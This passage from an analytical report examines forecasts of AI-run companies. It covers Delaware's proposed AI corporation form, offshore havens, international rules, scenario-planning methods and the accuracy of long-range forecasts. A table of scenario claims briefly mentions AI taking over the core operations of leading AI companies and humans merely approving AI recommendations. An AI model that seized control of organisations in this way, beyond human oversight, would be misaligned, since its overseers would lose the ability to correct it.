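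Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new legal form would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues, according to Spotlight Delaware, but the sandbox itself could not deliver that. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, compared with $300 for an LLC. A dozen AICs that paid twice before the Act expired would bring in $24,000. Delaware would need 21,000 AICs to add 1% to the $2.1 billion. The largest corporations each pay $250,000 a year, so losing one would cancel out a year's fees from 250 AICs.

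Delaware's motive makes more sense as a defence of its position. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) found that Delaware gained four large public companies from other jurisdictions in 2022–2023 but lost a net 11 from the start of 2024 to mid-2025. The share of companies going public that were incorporated in Delaware fell from over 80% in 2022–2024 to just under 62% in 2025, according to *DExit* (2026), while Nevada took nearly 17% and Texas just under 4%. Ten companies moved to Texas in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising ‘DExit’ Trend* (2026).

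While a few famous companies left Delaware, smaller ones were incorporating there in greater numbers. EIN Presswire's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* reports that Delaware averaged 1,090 new corporations a week in 2020–2024 and 309 more a week in 2025. The rise began before the state announced Senate Bill 21, its law to reassure controlling owners, so the law may not explain it. Forecasters should also be careful not to treat the famous departures as evidence that Delaware is losing its business.

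The three states compete for companies by changing their laws. *The State of US Reincorporations*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes new legislation in all three, although most of the companies that have moved have large or controlling shareholders. If AI-run companies became valuable customers, Texas or Nevada could probably copy the AIC within a legislative session or two. The investor Mark Cuban made the commercial case to governors, saying "First to market makes a killing", according to TechRadar.

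Scholars have argued for fifty years about whether this competition improves the law. William Cary wrote in 1974 that Delaware attracted managers by weakening shareholder protections, and called it a race for the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers had a reason to choose good law. Winter's argument is much less reassuring for AICs. An AIC has one owner, who chooses both the law and the manager, so there are no outside shareholders to protect. The people at risk are creditors and strangers. A bank can charge an AIC more for a loan to cover its risk, but a stranger whose property is damaged had no chance to negotiate terms beforehand.

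The federal government limits how far states can go, and a permissive state law can lead to a stricter national one. Another law professor, Mark Roe, argued in 2003 that Delaware's real competitor is the federal government, which can take over any part of company law. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, told Delaware Public Media in November that the secrecy around the AIC plan and the state's partnership with Norm Ai had strengthened the case for such a takeover.

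### Would AI-run firms go offshore?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without a carefully designed American legal form, AI-run businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Fasken reports that critics call this a false choice because AI can stay inside companies that people run. The warning combines two claims, that owners would register abroad and that courts could not reach them if they did.

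Owners register companies offshore for convenience. In the first half of 2026, 109 of the 200 companies that went public in the United States were registered in the Cayman Islands and 57 in Delaware, according to *IPOs* (2026), which relays figures from the law professor Ben Edwards. But 112 of the 200 were SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a business later. They had no operations to move, and they raised their money under US securities law.

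Some companies also move their legal home from abroad to the United States. Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations* counts about 60 US public companies that have changed their legal home since January 2024. Around half left Delaware, the vast majority of them for Nevada. About 30% moved to Delaware, and roughly 40% of that group, or about seven companies, came from abroad, including from the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. Public companies have different needs from a one-owner AI company, so this is only weak evidence against the warning.

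Permissive laws can attract a DAO's registration without moving its programmers. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, passed a law in 2022 that lets DAOs register as LLCs. A DAO can do this without having any staff, servers or customers on the islands, so a count of registrations would be almost useless as a measure of activity there. The same is true in the Cayman Islands. The Arbitrum Foundation, which acts for one of the larger DAOs, is a Cayman company, but the firm that built Arbitrum's technology grew out of Princeton University in New Jersey.

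One case partly supports Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez. Wyoming created a new legal form for non-profit DAOs in 2024, and in 2025 the token holders of Uniswap, a large trading DAO, voted to adopt it. Better domestic law can apparently attract organisations that might otherwise have gone to the Cayman Islands. But a DAO with thousands of members had few good options in American law before 2024, whereas the owner of an AI-run shop can already form an ordinary LLC and so has less reason to register abroad.

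The second claim, that courts can't reach offshore firms, is weaker. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands, pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion, largely because it had served American customers without the required controls. Ooki DAO wasn't registered anywhere, and its founders had told members that handing control to a DAO would put the business beyond regulators' reach. But in 2023 a federal court in California treated it as a legal person, fined it about $640,000 and ordered its website shut down. Nobody defended the DAO in court, though, and collecting a fine from anonymous token holders is harder than winning the judgment.

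An owner's choice can be put in numbers. Let L be what a permissive offshore form saves each year in expected liability, C the extra cost of fees and banking, p the chance that the main market refuses to recognise the company, and M the loss if it does. Registering offshore pays only if

p < (L − C) ÷ M

With invented values of $5,000 for L, $3,000 for C and $100,000 for M, the owner should go offshore only if the chance of refusal is below 2%. A real business should not take much risk for a small legal advantage. The calculation differs for a fraudster with no customers to keep and no intention of paying anyone, but a fraudster would not apply to Delaware's sandbox anyway, since under the draft, applicants would provide a named contact and their record of convictions, judgments and investigations.

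Shipping shows how countries can influence havens without abolishing them. The Marshall Islands has one of the world's largest ship registries, but a company manages it from Virginia, and most of the ships have no reason to visit the islands. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports, whatever flag the ships fly. They publish lists that rank flags by how often inspectors detain their ships, and they inspect ships under badly ranked flags more often. This gives registries a reason to maintain standards, and the Marshall Islands has kept a place on the best list. Banks and payment companies could put similar pressure on havens for AI-run companies, because nearly all of those companies need to receive money.

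### The EU, the United States and China

The major powers have no general laws on companies managed by AI, but their differing rules on AI models and company officers affect where such a company could trade.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind that AI managers run on. It can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would affect every business that relied on the model, including those whose AI managers had caused no problems.

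The EU's rules on high-risk uses are more direct. They cover AI that recruits staff or evaluates their work, and require that a person can oversee and override it. Under the delay that the National Law Review described in July 2026, the first of these duties apply from 2 December 2027. If Mona, the agent that managed the Stockholm café, still hired or assessed baristas then, a person would have to be able to overrule it, whatever the law where the company was registered. A shop with no employees might avoid these particular duties.

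The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments to govern AI, such as the September accord between the White House and six companies, and leaves company law to the states. China has detailed rules for AI services offered to the public and requires providers to register many of them with the authorities. Its company law also requires every company to have a legal representative, a person who acts in its name. A court can bar that person from leaving the country if the company has unpaid debts. Software could make a Chinese company's daily decisions, but someone would still be personally accountable for them.

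Access to AI models already differs by country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so an AI manager built on one of them could not easily open a branch there. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls make it harder to train and serve the best models at scale there, but they hardly affect a single shop whose agent needs only a little rented server time.

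The two countries still have some contact. According to Axios, after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks that it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The channel and the talks are useful for avoiding a crisis, but they are not evidence that either country will recognise the other's AI-managed companies.

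Any agreement on company rules would also need a way to check compliance. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what software it runs. Checking a company could be harder still, because an inspector would have to find out whether the named manager makes the decisions or just approves whatever the software proposes. The think tank also suggests that serious cooperation may become possible only after serious incidents. It adds that the EU depends on advanced AI built elsewhere, so a strict European rule could leave its businesses with fewer models to choose from.

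### Why a ban on models would leak

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and its developer cannot withdraw those copies. If a government orders a company to stop selling access to a closed model, the service ends that day. The same order for an open-weight model would stop official downloads and hosted services in that country, but existing copies would keep working.

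This matters only if the open models are good enough to manage a business. In February 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai reported that its open-weight model GLM-5 finished Vending-Bench 2, the simulated year of running a vending machine, with about $4,400, a little over half of what Claude Opus 4.6 made at about the same time. Developers have released stronger open models since. Running a real shop is harder than the simulation, but if a ban covered only the leading closed models, owners would probably have a usable substitute within a year or so.

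A ban aimed at businesses would work better than one aimed at models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of AI-run companies in a country use closed models, and half of those can switch to an open one. After a ban on models, 60% of the companies would still have an AI manager. If 90% of those also need a domestic bank or payment company, and the government forbids banks and payment companies to serve them, only 6% of the original companies would survive. These would be companies that trade entirely online and take payment in cryptocurrency.

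Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, suggests what would happen if a country banned AI-run companies. The US Treasury put it under sanctions in 2022. Its use fell sharply but didn't stop, because nobody could switch off its core smart contracts, which ran on a blockchain. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, since contracts that nobody can own or change are not property. An AI manager is easier to stop than such a contract because it needs a computer that somebody pays for, but copies of it could move to a country without the ban.

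### Three possible arrangements

These pressures could lead to three broad arrangements. Under mutual recognition, a company lawfully run by AI in its home country could trade in most large economies and keep its owner's limited liability. Under regional blocs, each group of countries would accept only companies that met its own rules. Under permissive havens, most large economies would refuse to create special legal forms for AI-run companies, and owners would register in small jurisdictions that offered them.

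| Arrangement | Signs that it is approaching | Misleading signs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Regulators sign agreements to admit each other's AI-managed companies; a foreign court upholds an owner's limited liability | Joint statements on AI safety |
| Regional blocs | Countries require a locally approved model or a local person who answers for the company | Different rules that one company can easily meet together |
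| Permissive havens | Registrations in small jurisdictions grow alongside sales to customers elsewhere; banks start refusing companies from named places | Registrations by companies that never trade |

Delaware's draft would let the committee that runs the sandbox make agreements with foreign regulators, so that AICs could operate abroad and outside companies could join the sandbox. The clause only permits the committee to negotiate, but the first such agreement would be a clear sign of mutual recognition.

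Traces of mutual recognition, regional blocs and havens exist already, so a forecaster needs a rule for telling them apart. One rule would be to ask a panel of lawyers in each of the ten largest economies, on a fixed date, which foreign AI-managed companies that economy accepts. If at least six economies accept them from all the others, the result counts as mutual recognition. If fewer do, but at least six accept them from an agreed group, it counts as regional blocs. If neither holds, and more than half of such companies are registered in places that provide under 1% of their sales, it counts as havens. Any other result counts as none of the three.

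Even with a clear rule, the probabilities are hard to estimate. Good reference classes are scarce. English companies in Germany had a common court that could force recognition, and ships have to enter ports where inspectors can board them, but neither applies to an AI-run software business. Governments also watch one another, so their decisions are far from independent. Suppose the United States, the EU and China each have a 30% chance of accepting foreign AI-managed companies by 2033. If their choices were independent, the chance of all three accepting them would be 0.3³, or about 3%. If the same event decided all three, such as several years without a serious incident, the chance could be as high as 30%, and nobody has the data to choose a figure within that range.

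A forecaster should also give substantial probability to the possibility that none of the three happens. Owners could keep using ordinary companies and name a human director who approves whatever the software proposes. Foreign governments would then see a normal company and might never have to decide whether to recognise an AI-managed one.

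## Combining the drivers into scenarios

Capability, law and relations between countries affect one another. If AI improves quickly at managing companies, more owners will ask legislators to allow AI managers, and there will probably be more accidents. Both could change what foreign governments accept. A forecaster who has estimated each driver separately still has to work out which combinations are possible and how likely each one is.

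Government agencies in the United States and France began building scenarios in the 1950s, for decisions whose effects would last decades. Royal Dutch Shell took up the practice in the late 1960s, and its response to the 1973 oil shock drew other companies' interest (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios. The main methods for building them now include two-axis grids, morphological analysis and probability trees.

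### Two-axis grids

The planner lists the drivers and rates each for its impact and its uncertainty. She picks two that rate high on both, gives each two opposite ends and crosses them. This produces four corners, and she writes a story for each one. For AI-run organisations, the grid might look like this:

| | Large economies allow AI managers | Large economies forbid them |
|---|---|---|
| AI can run a small firm reliably | Owners openly hand over management | Owners name a human director who approves whatever the software proposes |
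| AI cannot run a small firm reliably | Legislators create legal forms that few people use | Ordinary companies carry on as before |

The grid's four scenarios are easy to remember and discuss, but its two axes leave out every other driver. One of these is relations between countries, which could determine whether an AI-managed Delaware company can trade in France.

The choice of axes also limits what scenarios can explain. The OECD (2024) based four scenarios for global AI governance mainly on two axes, "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". In the best scenario the world achieves both, and in the worst it achieves neither. Both axes are goals more than causes, so the grid ranks four outcomes but cannot by itself explain how the world would reach them.

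Planners can also choose the wrong drivers. Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, searched an academic database for work on AI's effects and had a program sort the results into six topics, including molecular medicine and cancer. They rated digital education, renewable energy and financial markets high on both impact and uncertainty. They gave machine learning only medium uncertainty, so the future of AI itself was not among the drivers of their AI scenarios. A database search finds what academics write about, which may have little to do with what will shape the next fifteen years.

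### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more drivers. The planner lists the possible states of each driver, writes out every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. She then groups the rest into a manageable number of scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations used this method between August 2024 and April 2025 to build scenarios for advanced AI. Its researchers began with 25 drivers and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers.

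To avoid judging 512 futures one by one, the researchers looked for pairs and triplets of answers that do not go together. Ruling out a pair removes 128 combinations, and ruling out a triplet removes 64. For example, they ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as an urgent security matter. They describe four such exclusions, which together would leave 210 combinations. They then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, so the narrowing depended far more on their judgement than on the rules. Similarly, the British Government Office for Science combined six critical uncertainties into five stories for *AI Scenarios 2030*.

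Exclusions are the weak point of this method, because nobody looks again at a future that was wrongly excluded. The Centre's researchers ruled out futures with no treaty in which one developer leads all others by at least a year while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Under those definitions the leader cannot be American, so the rule removes every treaty-free future in which a Chinese company is at least a year ahead of all others. The researchers probably did not intend this, since their explanation of the rule defines the American lead differently from their list of drivers.

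### Twenty-seven futures for AI-run organisations

A small case shows the whole procedure. It describes the world in December 2033 with three drivers, each of which has three states:

- **Capability:** AI can run a simple shop for a year without frequent rescue by the end of 2029 (fast), between 2030 and 2033 (steady), or not by then (slow).
- **Law:** most large economies bar AI from managing companies (restrictive), leave ordinary company law as it is (unchanged), or create special forms like Delaware's proposed AIC (new forms).
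- **Relations between countries:** mutual recognition, regional blocs or permissive havens.

That makes 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, combinations. Four exclusions reduce them to 18.

| Excluded combination | Reason | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forms with permissive havens | Havens, by definition, arise when most large economies refuse to create such forms | 3 | 24 |
| Restrictive law with mutual recognition | A country that bars AI managers at home is unlikely to admit foreign companies run by them | 3 | 21 |
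| Slow capability with mutual recognition | Governments have little reason to negotiate about companies that barely exist | 2 | 19 |
| Slow capability with new forms | Most large economies are unlikely to legislate for managers that do not work | 1 | 18 |

Only the clash between new forms and havens follows from the definitions. The other exclusions are judgements that could each be wrong. In *Centros*, a court made Denmark accept a company whose owners had formed it to avoid Danish law, so a country might have to admit companies that it would not allow at home. Delaware's officials drafted their bill before anybody had shown that AI could run an ordinary shop at a profit. A careful forecaster would give the other combinations a small probability instead of excluding them.

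Eighteen combinations are still too many to use, so the planner groups them by what would change for the owner of the online shop. In the four where AI capability grows slowly, AI remains an assistant. In another four, AI could manage the shop, but the law requires a person to do it. In four more, the AI-managed shop can trade in most large economies. In the remaining six, it can trade only within its own bloc or has to register in a haven and rely on customers' governments not objecting.

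### Probability trees

A probability tree adds the probabilities that the grid and the list of combinations lack. The forecaster puts the uncertainties in order, usually with causes before effects, and splits each into states whose probabilities add up to 100%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that scenario, as with the chain of steps for Delaware's bill.

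Here is the branch with fast capability, new legal forms and regional blocs. All the numbers are invented.

P(fast) × P(new forms | fast) × P(blocs | fast and new forms) = 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.03

The story has a 3% chance. At the last split, 15% goes to mutual recognition and nothing goes to havens, because the definitions rule them out. The other 45% goes to "none of the three", which was missing from the 27 combinations. Writing a tree forces the forecaster to notice such gaps because the probabilities at each split have to add up to 100%.

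Most forecasting questions concern a single event, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the branches that contain it. Suppose fast, steady and slow capability growth have probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, and new legal forms follow in 25%, 15% and 2% of those cases, respectively. The overall probability of new legal forms is then 7.5% + 6.75% + 0.5%, or about 15%.

A tree can look more precise than it is. If each of the three probabilities on the branch could be a third lower or higher than estimated, the story's probability could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 7%. The total probability of a single event, summed across branches, is usually less uncertain because errors on different branches can partly cancel out.

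### A company history written from 2041

*A brief history of the automated corporation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a single scenario without probabilities. It looks back from 2041 on how companies automated one workflow after another until nobody was left in management. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, but they are "mostly gimmicks", and their human boards do much of the managing. Companies with automated management then undercut their slower rivals on price. By 2041 a clear majority of new companies are essentially AI-run. Nearly every country still requires human directors, but many of them let AI do their work.

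The main drivers are price competition and data about which management practices work. Laws mostly change in response to events. After scandals and lawsuits in 2036, the United States and the EU make providers of AI management services liable when their services help a client break the law. The leading providers then refuse such work, but small companies offer it. These companies go bankrupt when a client is caught, but their owners still make a profit on average.

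The essay assumes, without defending the assumption, that progress stays gradual enough for companies to reorganise around it. In the story, technology advances 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2030–2035 as it did a decade earlier. A commenter objected that if AI speeds up its own development, this way of organising companies could become outdated almost as soon as it appears. The essay also assumes, again without a defence, that companies automate through specialised tools used briefly rather than general-purpose agents that stay in charge for months. The trials of 2025 and 2026 instead used general-purpose models, Claudius, Luna and Mona, as continuing managers. But those businesses were tiny, and large companies may still automate one workflow at a time.

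The story also makes an assumption about how to count harm. In it, automated firms cause much less harm that anyone can take to court than the human-run firms they replaced. That figure could be low partly because victims gain little by suing a bankrupt provider, so some harm would never reach a court.

The essay is explicitly not a prediction, so a wrong date would not refute it, but forecasters can still turn its dated claims into questions. A question about the 2032 claim would need to define "worker", because a company with no employees might hire contractors to restock its shelves. The date may also be too late, since HurumoAI, which was also partly a demonstration, already had AI agents in almost every role in 2026.

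### Ten endings for advanced AI

The Centre's researchers developed their combinations into five scenarios, each with two endings, in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025). They arrange the scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, but admit that they do not define these axes precisely. In Plateau, good training data runs short. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. Diplomacy describes international cooperation, Arms Race describes international rivalry, and in Take-off AI automates its own development.

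Each scenario comes with a list of assumptions, which the essay about 2041 lacks. Other assumptions are built into the method. The researchers left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because they thought such futures unlikely. The share of the ten endings that contain a disaster is therefore not an estimate of the probability of disaster. None of the Centre's drivers concerns company law or liability, so the scenarios cannot be used to judge whether a law like Delaware's would make any difference.

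*The future of AI*, the Centre's web version, shows that the year-by-year format produces many checkable claims. Some of those most relevant to AI-run organisations are below, along with the essay's claims.

| Story | Claim | Date | What a question would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big AI, "The agent economy" | The US in effect bans open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 2027 | Whether a restriction on cloud providers counts |
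| Big AI, "Silicon blackmail" | AI manages core operations at the five leading AI companies | By late 2028 | Which decisions people still make |
| Take-off | AI runs entire organisations, and human leaders approve its recommendations | 2030 | How many organisations, and how often leaders refuse |
| *Looking back from 2041* | First corporations without human workers | 2032 | Whether contractors count as workers |
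| *Looking back from 2041* | US and EU make providers of AI management services liable for helping clients break the law | After the scandals of 2036 | Whether existing liability law already does this |

A few of the Centre's claims can already be checked. In the Plateau scenario, progress has slowed further by late 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is evidence against this. In the Diplomacy scenario, alarming safety tests lead to a pause in development. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were brief, and no international agreement required them.

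An early match like this is weak evidence of which ending will follow, because the researchers deliberately gave some scenarios the same opening years and let them diverge at a later event. Seeing an event that two scenarios share does not change the odds between them. A forecaster should look for events that one scenario includes and the others exclude, such as an American ban on releasing open-weight models in 2027.

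Numbers make it easier to check a scenario for inconsistencies that a word like "enormous" would hide. In Take-off, models trained with more than 10²⁹ operations exist by the summer of 2028. But the Centre's separate projection starts from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and multiplies by at most 3.5 a year, which gives at most about 7 × 10²⁸ for 2028, even without the slowdown that the researchers also assume. The gap is small for a long-range forecast, and the two figures may count training differently.

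### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

One possible story has five steps: AI learns to run shops, owners adopt it, a scandal follows, legislators respond, and other countries copy the new law. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, multiplying the probabilities, as for Delaware's bill, gives the whole story only a 33% chance. Yet readers often find the full story more convincing than the claim that many countries will pass such a law.

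People make the conjunction error when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They told people about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The great majority ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

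In a second experiment, in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, when it should have lowered it. Some critics defend the answers in the first experiment as reasonable because people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". That cannot explain the Istanbul result, because nobody there compared the two statements.

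People seem to make this error largely because they see a causal link between the details. In another test, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age referred to a different man, the error rate fell to 29%. Scenarios consist almost entirely of causal links, so their readers are especially prone to this error.

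Stories also distract people from outcomes that can happen in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a careful plan that fails. If an AI-run shop could fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 3% chance, it has a 46% chance of failing in at least one of them. No single failure would make a convincing story, so a planner who judges by stories may overlook the combined risk.

Knowing about the error offers limited protection. *Burdensome Details*, an essay about the Istanbul result, notes that people can correct themselves when they see the two statements side by side, but that this does not fix the general problem. Readers of a scenario see only the detailed version. A forecaster can reduce the risk by writing down the chance of the final event before reading any story about it. If the story later seems more likely than the event did, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

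### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

Supporters of scenarios know about the conjunction error, and some think it can be useful. Schoemaker, a management scholar, argued in 1993 that a vivid story makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise ignore, so one bias counteracts another. In his experiments, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. But in a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who read scenarios about matters such as the murder rate in Chicago became more confident in their forecasts than students who read none.

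Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on executives and officials at three American transport agencies, who judged possible investments in roads, railways and ports over 30 years. In one workshop, 69.5% of the judgements changed after participants had considered several scenarios, but their average confidence was almost the same before (0.811) and after (0.814). The study had no control group, and nobody can know for decades whether the new judgements were better.

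Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast demand for phones and tablets. All saw 20 weeks of past sales, which varied randomly around 125 units, and some also read a best-case and a worst-case story for each product.

| Group | Average error, in units |
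|---|---|
| Sales figures only | 16.9 |
| Sales figures and mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Sales figures and strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The scenarios raised the average error by about 40% and did not reduce overconfidence. All but six of the 408 estimates of how much sales vary were too low. The students seem to have believed whichever story agreed with the latest week's sales and discounted the other. Readers of AI scenarios could easily do the same, favouring Take-off after an impressive new model and Plateau after a disappointing one. But the experiment covered only a week ahead and used data with no trend, so it is weaker evidence about questions that reach to 2041, for which no such data exist.

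Taken together, these experiments give no good reason to expect that reading a set of scenarios will make a forecaster better calibrated.

### Scenarios as tests of decisions

Scenario planners reply that scenarios are meant to test whether a decision would work in several different futures, not to predict which one will happen. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends the approach for AI governance because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions there. *Scenario planning* reports that Arie de Geus, who headed Shell's planning group, concluded that the benefit came mainly from the decisions people made after writing the scenarios.

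A reliable off-switch and a readable log of the AI's decisions would help the shop's owner in all four groups of futures. Registering as an AIC would help only if such companies exist and other countries accept them. Hiring a human director on a five-year contract would help if the law became restrictive and would otherwise waste money. Planners call the off-switch and the log robust, meaning useful in most or all futures and wasteful in none, so the owner can choose them without estimating how likely each future is.

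There is some evidence that the exercise moves people towards such choices. At one of the agencies that Phadnis and colleagues studied, the share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65% to 50% after experts had considered several scenarios. But after working with just one scenario, experts who changed their minds tended to favour whatever was useful in that future. Reading only the essay about 2041 is therefore not a test of a decision, even if the essay clearly says it is not a prediction.

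The planners' reply fails when no option is robust. Suppose the human director would cost an extra $50,000 but save the owner $200,000 if the law became restrictive. The contract is worth signing only if the chance of a restrictive law is above 25%. Scenarios without probabilities don't show whether it is, so the owner will end up guessing a probability anyway, perhaps from how vivid the restrictive story was.

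It also fails when planners make claims about likelihood without giving probabilities. The Centre's researchers chose not to assign probabilities to their scenarios, yet one of their main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". That conclusion is a forecast and needs the same support as any other. Deciding which combinations are plausible enough to keep also requires a rough judgement of probability.

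GO-Science left all policy interventions out of its scenarios so that officials could use them to test policies. That makes sense for an official who wants to see what a new law would change, but it means the scenarios don't help someone forecast whether legislators will pass that law.

Some authors want people to judge their scenarios as forecasts. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* describes how Kokotajlo and his colleagues tried to write one detailed story that was as accurate as possible. They published it in 2025 as *AI 2027*. The essay's author planned to write shorter scenarios, wait a few months, see what came true and adjust the method. That works for scenarios about the next year, but a forecaster writing about 2041 would have to wait fifteen years to check the whole scenario and adjust the method.

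## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Researchers will have to wait fifteen years to score forecasts of the number of AI-run companies in 2041, but they have already scored a few forecasts made decades ago. The best evidence comes from forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders. Most of the scored forecasts about AI look no more than about three years ahead.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

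In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, and also how likely various borders were to change. After the last forecast period ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

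Some of the forecasters were specialists. In the group of 13, four had worked on nuclear weapons or their spread. In the group of 34, 11 had done so, and nine had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists. All of them chose probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and most finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

The nuclear questions covered 21 countries in each year, including Pakistan and Sweden. A country counted only if it declared that it had nuclear weapons and carried out a verified test. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The border questions covered 40 possible changes, nine of which happened within 25 years.

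The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Questions | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base-rate forecast | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
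| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecast gives every case in a given row the same probability, equal to the share of those cases that happened. Nobody could have known those shares in 1988 or 1997, so a forecaster who beats this benchmark has done well.

The scores get worse with distance partly because more things happen in 25 years than in five. A fairer measure is the share of the benchmark's error that a forecaster removes:

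skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ base-rate score)

At ten years, the nuclear specialists removed about two-thirds of the error, and both border groups removed about a third. At 25 years, the specialists still removed half, but the border groups removed only about an eighth. These figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places. They suggest that forecasters can know something useful about slow political changes ten years ahead, but that on some subjects they lose most of this advantage by 25 years.

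Nuclear specialists beat generalists because they were better at identifying which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to the rest, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists did no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the difference is that scientists understand what a country needs to build a bomb far better than anyone understands what causes borders to change.

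The sample is very small, however. The test of the specialists' advantage compares 126 scores, one for each candidate, survey year and period. Only ten of these concern a country that had gone nuclear by the date in question, and five of the ten are for Pakistan. The result therefore depends heavily on the forecasts for Pakistan.

In 1997 nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and generalists gave 13%. The specialists scored better because nobody used one. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better).

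### Why a new kind of organisation is harder to forecast

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, looking for events that happen in 5–25% of cases over 25 years. The countries already existed, other governments would notice a nuclear test, and specialists knew the warning signs. The researchers suspect that the answers to four questions could reproduce most of the specialists' nuclear forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or aid could make it stop.

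Nobody has a tested list like this for AI-run companies. Forecasters have no base rate to start from, and the rate could change quickly if the technology improves or a law passes. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when base rates are unstable.

Some questions about AI-run organisations are more like the nuclear questions than others. A forecast of how many US states will have a law on AI-managed companies in 2036 deserves more trust than a forecast of how many companies will be AI-run that year, even if the same person makes both with equal confidence. For the forecast about state laws, there is a fixed list of 50 states, a public record, and a history of LLC and DAO laws that gives a starting point, though with a wide range of rates. The forecaster has none of these when estimating the number of AI-run companies.

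### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s would make a much larger sample if people could score them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for collections of these forecasts on behalf of the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, but found it difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

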